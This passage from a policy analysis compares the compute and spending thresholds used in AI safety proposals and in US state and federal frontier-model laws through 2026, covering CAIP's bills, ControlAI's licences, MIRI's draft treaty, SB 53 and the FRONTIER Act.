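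OpenAI has not published a figure for either model, so this is an inference. Epoch AI calls it very likely and attributes it to limited time. Extra post-training was improving models far more per dollar than extra pre-training, but it requires many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data. The experiments and the final training both take longer on a large model, because the model has to attempt huge numbers of problems while it learns. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially from Anthropic in coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster. OpenAI therefore applied as much post-training as it could to a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5 in August 2025.

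GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search. If GPT-4.5 used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 used slightly less than 10^26, a law whose only test was a threshold of 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. These figures are only possibilities, but any threshold between the two models' true totals would have had the same effect.

CAIP's 2024 bill was better protected against this than a law based on compute alone. It would have required GPT-5 to be tested on the listed benchmarks if its training used at least 10^24 FLOP, which it almost certainly did. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably covers both models, and the Commission could designate GPT-5 even if it was below the threshold.

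A threshold based on all of a company's research computing would also have ranked the two models differently. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop if experiments are included. But experiments serve many models, and there is no obvious way to assign their compute to one. Such a rule would in practice regulate companies instead of models, as one of CAIP's critics had proposed in 2023.

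GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, although the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI notes that Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model, used more but did not clearly outperform its rivals. But it expected the pattern to end, and predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, as post-training matured and new data centres opened.

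### The models of 2026

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* places it first on a capabilities index that combines many tests, with a score of 166. The score doesn't show whether the prediction about its compute was right, because the usual way of inferring compute from scores doesn't work for reasoning models.

As of September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either developers have held back from runs that large, or they have done them without disclosing enough for anyone to measure them.

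Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. A fifth of that, running for 100 days at the speed assumed earlier, would perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. But OpenAI also uses these chips to run experiments and serve about a billion users, so the number of chips limits how large a training run could have been but doesn't show how large any run was.

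Financial disclosures have the same limitation. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, they disclosed their total spending on research computing, which Epoch AI compared with the cost of their final training runs. An outsider who wants to know the compute used for a single model still has to work out its share of the total.

An authority with legal powers could ask for a developer's chip records and cloud bills. Researchers, journalists and competitors cannot, so they can tell which side of a threshold a closed model falls on only when its training compute is far from that threshold. They can tell without xAI's records, for example, that Grok 4 used more than 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 is much harder to check because several of the leading closed models of 2025 may have used amounts within a factor of two or three of it.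 Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic treated that model as exempt from a law with a threshold of 10^26, no outsider could show that the company was wrong.

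## How advocates' drafts diverged in 2025

By April 2025 only one known model, xAI's Grok 3, had passed 10^26 FLOP. That month the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a rewritten bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which exempted any developer who spent less than $1 billion on training. In November a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which included a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Training at that level costs about $1.4 million. Both groups feared that advanced AI could kill millions of people or more, but the Center's threshold was roughly 700 times higher in dollar terms.

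### CAIP's billion-dollar exemption

The 2025 announcement mentions only one of the four permits in CAIP's 2024 bill, the one for deployment. The developer of a frontier system would first need independent auditors to confirm that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit. The bill covers only the largest general-purpose systems and exempts developers of narrow AI with limited applications.

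A cost test suits a deployment permit better than a training permit, because a developer knows what it has spent by the time it is ready to release a model. But the model already exists by then, and someone could steal it, or the developer could use it internally, before any official has seen an audit.

The announcement mentions no FLOP threshold or concern tiers, and it gives no reason for choosing $1 billion. On its page about the bill, the Center for AI Policy lists the main policies as permits based on private audits, hardware monitoring, liability reform, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The Center gives its reasoning in a separate policy brief.

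At the prices used earlier, the exemption converts to compute like this:

$1 billion ÷ $2 per chip-hour = 5 × 10^8 chip-hours

5 × 10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP would make the figure 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, so the conversion from dollars to compute is uncertain by a factor of about two.

At the lower figure, a billion dollars buys about 34 times GPT-4's estimated compute, and a new model like GPT-4 would probably have needed a permit under the 2024 bill. By that measure, the level at which a developer needed a permit rose about 34-fold in a year, while the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold. The lower figure is also 720 times the 10^24 threshold in the 2024 bill, but that comparison overstates how far CAIP moved, because crossing 10^24 had not triggered the need for a permit.

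### Which developers spent a billion dollars

How many companies the bill would have covered depends on what counts as spending on training, and the announcement doesn't define it.

| What counts | Developers above $1 billion in 2025 | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| The final training run of one model | None known | Fairly sure for disclosed and estimated runs, unknown for the rest |
| All of a developer's final training runs that year | Possibly xAI | Unsure |
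| All research and development computing that year | OpenAI, and probably several rivals | Fairly sure for OpenAI, an inference for the others |

On the narrowest reading, the bill would have regulated no known developer. Grok 4, the largest known training run, cost an estimated $490 million, less than half the exemption limit. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, has referred to audits of billion-dollar models, which suggests that the limit applies to the cost of each model, though he may have been speaking loosely.

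The announcement's wording is about what a developer spends, which suggests adding the costs of its models together. At the earlier prices, Grok 3 cost about $640 million, so xAI's two large training runs of 2025 would total $1.1 billion. That is too close to the threshold to be sure xAI crossed it, and the total may count some computing twice if xAI built Grok 4 on top of Grok 3.

If experiments and failed runs also count, the threshold is easy to reach. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2025, and any rival that spent about $1 billion would also have crossed the threshold. Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI probably did. DeepSeek is harder to judge, because the $5.6 million in chip time for DeepSeek-V3's final run doesn't include the cost of earlier research.

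The announcement also doesn't specify whether the $1 billion threshold applies to annual or cumulative spending. A developer that spends $250 million a year would never reach it under an annual test, but would after four years under a cumulative one.

A drafter can settle much of this with a definition. The FRONTIER Act of 2026, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company's accountants classify it. If CAIP's bill had used similar wording, OpenAI could hardly have argued that its experiments didn't count.

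### What a fixed sum buys in later years

If the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, an exemption set in dollars will cover larger and larger training runs, while a FLOP threshold set at the equivalent level in 2025 will be reached by runs that cost less and less.

| Year | Compute that $1 billion buys | Cost of 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $1 billion |
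| 2027 | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | $520 million |
| 2030 | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP | $190 million |
| 2035 | 2.0 × 10^28 FLOP | $37 million |

Better algorithms widen the exemption much faster than cheaper chips do. At the nine-month doubling rate, one operation in 2030 would achieve what took 100 operations in 2025. A developer just under the threshold could then train a model equivalent to one trained in 2025 on about 500 times the compute that $1 billion bought that year.

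The leading developers would probably not stay under the $1 billion threshold for long, though. If the largest runs use five times as much compute each year, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute, spending on those runs grows about 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, the cost of the largest run would have risen from Grok 4's $490 million to $1 billion in about seven months, but no known run has cost that much. A fixed dollar threshold therefore tends to cover whoever is ahead and exempt those who reach the same capabilities later at lower cost.

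That may be a reasonable tradeoff. Auditors would have examined the leaders' models first, so the government would know roughly what to expect from the exempt developers a few years later. But it couldn't stop those developers from releasing a dangerous model unless it lowered the threshold or used the bill's emergency powers. Some drafters have instead prepared to raise their thresholds. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says an official could raise that bill's spending threshold by rule, although the threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities.

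### ControlAI's limit on speed

ControlAI kept to compute but measured it in two ways. In an undated brief written after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the group proposed turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that would issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP, which requires a plan for reducing risks and for shutting down a system that turns out to be too dangerous
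- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, which must track their hardware and check who their customers are
- an application licence for anyone building on a licensed model, with automatic approval unless the application makes the model significantly more capable

The brief gives no reason for either number. The first matches the EU's threshold, so ControlAI may have borrowed it. In 2023 ControlAI's Miotti and Wasil wanted a ban above 10^24 FLOP. The brief instead bans systems of any size that have certain capabilities, including general intelligence beyond the human level and the ability to improve other AI systems.

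A data centre's speed limits how much training it can do in a given time. At exactly 10^17 FLOP/s, 100 days of computing comes to:

10^17 FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds = 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP

This total is roughly equal to the training compute of Llama 2 70B, and it assumes that the chips run at top speed throughout. At 40% utilisation, it falls to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An unlicensed data centre just below the limit would need more than three years at top speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, or nearly eight years at 40% utilisation. A patient developer could in principle do this, but the model would be long out of date by the time it was finished.

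ControlAI's hardware threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is the speed of about 100 H100 chips. A developer would need about 2,900 of them to reach its training threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so the hardware threshold is 29 times lower than the training threshold seems to require. ControlAI may have set it this low to make evasion harder, since a developer who wanted to avoid licensed data centres would have to split the run among 29 unlicensed ones and synchronise them over slow connections. However, the regulator would have to license any company or university with around $3 million worth of chips, including many that will never train a large model.

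Licensing hardware helps with the problem of secrecy. Outsiders can't tell whether some closed models are above 10^26 FLOP, but an inspector can count the chips in a building without knowing anything about the model. CAIP's 2025 bill included a lighter version of hardware licensing. It would have required the largest data centres to check their customers, and wholesalers to report when they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, so even CAIP set a low threshold where it asked only for information.

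### MIRI's ban at 10^24

Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has four main limits:

| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved techniques and wait for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may train an existing model further than this |
| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may train any model further than this |
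| 16 H100s or equivalent | Nobody may keep a larger cluster outside a monitored facility |

An international body could make exceptions for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine. Developers would have to count operations in whichever way gives the higher total, so they couldn't get under a limit by using less precise numbers.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they argue that nobody can predict capabilities before training or knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. They think setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they set the ban below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, leaving a margin for better ones. The 10^23 limit deals with models that are already public, which governments can't recall but can stop people from modifying heavily. They chose 10^22 because models of that size had seemed harmless and because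 a hobbyist would not exceed it by accident, since reaching it takes 16 H100s about a week. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the overall purpose as preventing superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use.

This is a reason to choose a low threshold, but it supports 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 about as well, and Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the ban's threshold is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. They compare the ban to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap existing warships. The draft limits new training but leaves existing models in use, because no government could delete every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

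The limit on chips backs up the limits on training. Sixteen H100s have a combined top speed of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a sixth of ControlAI's figure. At that speed a run of 10^24 FLOP takes two years, or five years at 40% utilisation, which should deter almost anyone. The chip limit protects the 10^23 limit much less well. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at top speed, or in six months at 40% utilisation, which is slow but feasible for the kind of modification that limit forbids.

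Better algorithms would quickly weaken the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the limit would have to shrink to a single chip in two and a half years to keep the same level of control. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so after about another one to two years the limit would have to fall to the capacity of an ordinary home PC. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring people's home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

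The MIRI draft agreement would ban or control research on more efficient training methods and faster AI chips. Gladstone had suggested something similar in 2024, but the MIRI draft's thresholds depend on the restriction, because one invention can use up several years of margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years' normal progress. The head of the international body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting was a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the US and China agreed to it.

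### Different aims, different numbers

The table shows how the drafts would have treated a new training run as large as those used for some familiar models. For CAIP's bill, it uses the narrowest reading, which counts only the final run.

| A run the size of | Chip time | CAIP, 2025 | ControlAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | $1 million | Exempt | No training licence | Inspectors must approve |
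| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | Exempt | No training licence | Ban |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $53 million | Exempt | Training licence | Ban |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | Exempt | Training licence | Ban |

The gap between the Center for AI Policy's (CAIP) draft and MIRI's has little to do with how dangerous each group thought AI was. CAIP described its bill as ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but close to the minimum that would give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival". It thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better if anyone could enact and enforce one. But when its lobbyists raised a ban or a pause with congressional staff, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended, whereas they were invited back when they proposed mandatory audits.

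CAIP was writing for Congress, and it had revised its bill to appeal more to Republicans. Private auditors would do much of what officials would have done under the 2024 version. "We're not trying to stop AI progress," Green-Lowe said in the announcement. A high threshold helps such a bill because it regulates fewer companies, so fewer have a reason to lobby against it, and a sponsor can truthfully tell voters that no local start-up will need a permit.

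Scher and colleagues accepted that no government was ready to adopt their agreement, so they could ask what would work without considering how many companies would object. A cap meant to stop progress has to be lower than the compute used to train the leading models, because otherwise developers can keep building models that large while their methods improve. It also has to be low enough that developers can't use unmonitored chips to close the gap between the cap and the compute used for those models.

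These aims explain why one threshold is high and the other low, but not why CAIP chose $1 billion. At $100 million, the bill would have applied to very few companies. Of the models whose compute outsiders have estimated, only those from xAI, Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI cost more than that for the final run. Raising the threshold to $1 billion would have exempted few companies, and on the narrowest reading it would have left none covered. CAIP may have expected costs to rise quickly, or meant to count far more than the final run. Either would make the figure more sensible, but both are guesses.

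ControlAI fits the pattern less well. Like MIRI, it wanted to prevent superintelligence, but it let developers use ten times as much compute as MIRI's limit before they needed a training licence. It could set a higher threshold because its ban applied to capabilities. But that ban requires a regulator to recognise a system that surpasses human intelligence, ideally before it is built. Miotti and Wasil had argued in 2023 that no reliable tests for dangerous abilities existed, and ControlAI doesn't explain in its brief how a regulator would identify such a system without them.

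CAIP and MIRI were closer on hardware than on training. MIRI expected governments to reach its agreement in stages, starting with each country keeping track of its own AI chips. CAIP wanted chip reporting partly so that the government could order a pause later, since the government had no list of the country's data centres at the time and no quick way to make one.

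## The single line that US laws adopted

None of the advocates' thresholds became US law. California, New York and Illinois now have statutes on the most capable AI models, and all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's executive order. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, traces the number in most state bills to that order. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado writes that the number has no strong technical basis.

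### SB 1047 and the cost test

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, would have imposed much heavier duties at the 10^26 threshold than the order did. Developers would have had to submit safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and be able to shut a model down completely. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recounts that most supporters defended the threshold as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4.

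Critics objected that the bill would cover more and more ordinary developers as computing got cheaper. An amendment therefore added a second condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to an analysis by California Assembly staff.

At the prices used earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the cost test would have exempted nobody at first. After about a year of falling prices, it could have exempted developers who used more than 10^26 FLOP, and by 2030 a developer could have used 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP before spending $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the cost test could have exempted such developers from the start.

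The bill treated a modified model as new if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. That much compute costs about $42 million, so for roughly the first four years, any fine-tuning that met the compute threshold would also have met the cost threshold. A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds after 2027, but not the dollar ones. Even if it had lowered the 10^26 threshold as algorithms improved, any model that cost less than $100 million to train would still have been exempt.

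Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection was an argument for a lower threshold or a different test, but the California law he signed a year later kept the threshold at 10^26 operations and reduced developers' duties.

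### A Senate bill with a veto instead of a licence

In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were available to users in the United States and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations.

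The bill did not require a licence. Before releasing a model, a developer had to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and send in the results. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the release if it found the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison.

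Unlike a licensing bill, S.5616 would apparently have let a developer release a model if it had submitted its results and heard nothing from officials, since the bill did not require it to wait for approval. CAIP's 2024 bill would have barred a developer from going ahead without a permit. The Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation under S.5616, which might have brought it closer to a licence in practice.

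The office could consider only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Loss of control, the main reason Gladstone and MIRI gave for banning large models, was outside its remit unless it led to one of those risks. Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, would have had to report them. ControlAI wanted to require licences for data centres with a thousandth of that capacity.

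S.5616 went to the Senate Commerce Committee two weeks before that Congress ended, and lapsed with it.

### Three states, one definition

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect in January 2026. The law has no cost test. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer with extra duties.

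A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each model, covering its intended uses and restrictions, although CSIS treats the revenue test as a condition for being covered at all. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

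Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025 they added a requirement for outside evaluation, then removed it before the final vote. The last amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. The analysis lists the youth advocacy group Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project among the bill's sponsors. Some safety advocates therefore backed a law that set its compute threshold at 10^26 but gave the government no power to refuse anything, a few months after CAIP had proposed deployment permits. Their support doesn't mean they thought 10^26 was the right threshold for a licence.

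New York's RAISE Act initially differed more from California's version. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with the same two conditions as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from larger ones if the distillation cost at least $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December, and amendments in March 2026 replaced both the threshold and the distillation provision with California's language. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the act's start date.

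Removing the cost floor widens the law's coverage, because runs above 10^26 will stay covered as they fall in price. Removing the distillation clause narrows it, because a small model distilled from a covered one can stay below the threshold, at least if regulators don't count the large model's compute. CSIS suggests that New York's legislators had realised that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, so naming only distillation would not solve the problem. But that is a reason to widen the clause, and it seems more likely that they deleted it to match California's wording.

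Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 and has since become law. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large developers to undergo independent audits. Illinois and New York also give developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

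Michigan's H.B. 4668, which is not close to passing, has no FLOP threshold. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute, but only if its developer had spent at least $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months, which would keep small firms out. At the earlier prices, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.6% of the usual 10^26 threshold.

### The federal drafts of 2026

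On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It kept the 10^26 threshold but exempted any company with revenue of $50 million or less, even from the basic duties. Large developers, again defined as those with revenue above $500 million, would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models.

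The sponsors then split the draft. Eleven bills on subjects such as research funding cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to a different committee (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In the seven weeks between the two texts, the revenue tests changed considerably. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three classes of developer:

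| Class | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports, report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish a safety framework, register, undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion in 36 months | Give an independent verifier continuous access |

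The $1 billion threshold matches the exemption in CAIP's 2025 bill, but the FRONTIER Act specifies the period over which spending is counted and counts affiliated companies together. A developer that spends $250 million a year would total $750 million over three years and stay out of the large class.

The act's one provision beyond disclosure lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if he or she finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a fresh finding. Of the provisions in these federal bills, this is the nearest to CAIP's emergency powers, but it isn't licensing, because a company may otherwise build models freely.

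The official who can raise the act's spending threshold can also raise its compute and revenue thresholds. The summary mentions no power to lower any of them, the reverse of the ratchet in CAIP's 2024 bill. At the nine-month doubling rate, a developer in December 2026 needs about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match what took 10^26 when Biden signed his order. On that estimate, the unchanged threshold is nearly 20 times more lenient than it was then.

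Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first. Democrats won both houses in November, and Trahan is rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

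Trahan's rewrite could also affect whether 10^26 remains the only threshold. The July text would stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the version Trahan outlined on 19 November would not override more protective state laws. A state could then presumably choose 10^25, if the courts accepted that a lower threshold is more protective.

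### What revenue measures

A second compute threshold at, say, 10^27 FLOP would have created a tier with heavier duties without requiring companies' financial accounts. But like any FLOP threshold, it would reach smaller companies as computing got cheaper. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion at the earlier prices and would cost about $51 million in 2035. A revenue test keeps the heavier duties on companies that can afford lawyers and auditors.

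Revenue is also easier to check. Outsiders cannot tell whether several leading models are above 10^26, but a company's accounts usually settle whether it earned $500 million. (The compute question doesn't go away, because a company has to train one model above 10^26 before its revenue matters.)

Revenue doesn't measure danger. Two companies could train identical models, and only the one with more sales would have to publish a safety framework. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have defended their tiers mostly by citing regulatory burden. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," said Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

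The test works worst for a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell. Under SB 53, such a company could spend several billion dollars on a model and have only the basic duties. The FRONTIER Act's spending test partly addresses this, but a developer would still need $50 million in revenue to count as large. The reason for that minimum isn't obvious, since a company that can spend $1 billion can pay for an audit.

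### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and mainly regulate companies rather than models. Their rules might, for example, cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They wrote this before Ball joined the White House science office.

They first argue that compute thresholds already failed to cover important models. OpenAI released o1 shortly before Newsom's veto (they say just after), along with a much smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many leading models at coding. The training compute for o1-mini was almost certainly below 10^26.

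They also think counting compute will become unmanageable. Distillation already raises questions about what to count, and legislators would also have to decide whether to include learning that continues after release. In a harder case they describe, a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a powerful new model below the threshold. A compute rule would need a way to trace the new model back to the covered one, and different states might choose different methods.

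Their strongest argument is that a law that examines models one at a time can miss risks that don't belong to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run dozens of small models together as one system, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows dangerous biology.

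For comparison, they point to US drug and banking law. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a bank's failure can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. AI companies are more like banks because they constantly change their models. This comparison supports ongoing supervision of large companies. The drug comparison fits better for a model that anyone can download, since the developer no longer controls it.

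The main drawback of their approach is a larger version of the one Newsom identified in SB 1047. A spending test would exempt a small company that reached dangerous capabilities cheaply. Larsen's 2023 definition would have covered a small company building on the best open model, but a $1 billion test would not. Whether these exemptions matter depends on how far such companies are behind the leaders and whether governments use that time to prepare.

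Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for a mixture, in which a model brings a company under the law and the duties then cover the company's wider activities. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act roughly work this way, though some of their duties still depend on the model. For example, if training GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26 FLOP and training GPT-5 used less, OpenAI would be a frontier developer but would not have to produce a transparency report on GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is the better model.

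### Stopping just below 10^26

A single threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it, at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some to exploit unclear counting rules to stay under it. Regulators would then have to investigate training records, which would burden both sides considerably without improving safety.

They give the best reply themselves, which is that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably pass any threshold set today. If a developer stayed below 10^26 operations while its rivals increased their compute fivefold each year, the rivals would be using 25 times as much after two years. They don't regard this as a full defence, because a threshold that every leading model passes will soon cover many ordinary models too.

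The reply was stronger before reasoning models. GPT-5 is some evidence that a developer can now sometimes use less compute without falling behind, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation could do so while giving up less than in 2023.

How many developers would want to stay below the threshold depends on the duties it triggers. Under SB 53, a developer just above 10^26 has to publish some documents and report accidents, so it has little reason to weaken a $140 million model to avoid them. If crossing the threshold meant waiting months for a permit that officials might refuse, stopping short would be much more attractive. Tests based on the company also reduce the incentive, because a developer can't stop counting as large by making its next model smaller. It could try to split itself into several firms, which is presumably why the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

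### A higher number for a lighter duty

The table compares these rules with the advocates' drafts.

| Text | Compute threshold | Second test | Main duty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | 10^26, 10^27 | Or dangerous capabilities | Approval before training | Proposal |
| CAIP, 2024 | 10^24 | 80% on a benchmark for permits | Registration and testing, then permits | Model bill |
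| CAIP, 2025 | None announced | $1 billion spent on training | Deployment permit | Model bill |
| ControlAI | 10^25 | None | Training licence | Proposal |
| MIRI, 2025 | 10^24 | None | Ban on training | Draft treaty |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 | $100 million in compute | Safety plan, ability to shut down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| S.5616 | 10^26 | General-purpose or high-risk field | Evaluation, possible ban on release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
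| SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the strictest duties | Disclosure, incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | As SB 53 | Disclosure, incident reports | Starts in January 2027 |
| SB 315 | 10^26 | As SB 53 | Disclosure, incident reports, audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | $50 million and $500 million revenue | Disclosure, incident reports, audits | Split up in July 2026 |
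| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and spending | Disclosure, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | In committee, under revision |

The state laws mainly require disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. None requires permission at any level of compute, so no state had to decide how much compute makes a model dangerous enough to need it. Their threshold is a hundred times higher than the advocates' numbers, but that doesn't show that legislators considered those numbers and found them too low.

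The US disclosure laws also start above most of the advocates' licensing thresholds, which is odd because lighter duties justify lower thresholds, and a disclosure law could reasonably start well below a licensing law. Legislators may have thought the danger much smaller than the advocates did, cared more about sparing companies paperwork, or copied a number that already had a precedent. None of these reasons would be evidence that models below 10^26 are safe. The EU requires evaluations from 10^25 and basic documentation from 10^23, so light duties at lower thresholds are at least workable.

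The 10^26 threshold matters more for the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders than for safety plans. A developer just below it can still choose to publish a safety plan, and little is lost if the law doesn't require one. But the Commerce Secretary could not use the act to suspend a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, however strong the evidence against it. Larsen had set his 2023 threshold early to avoid this problem.
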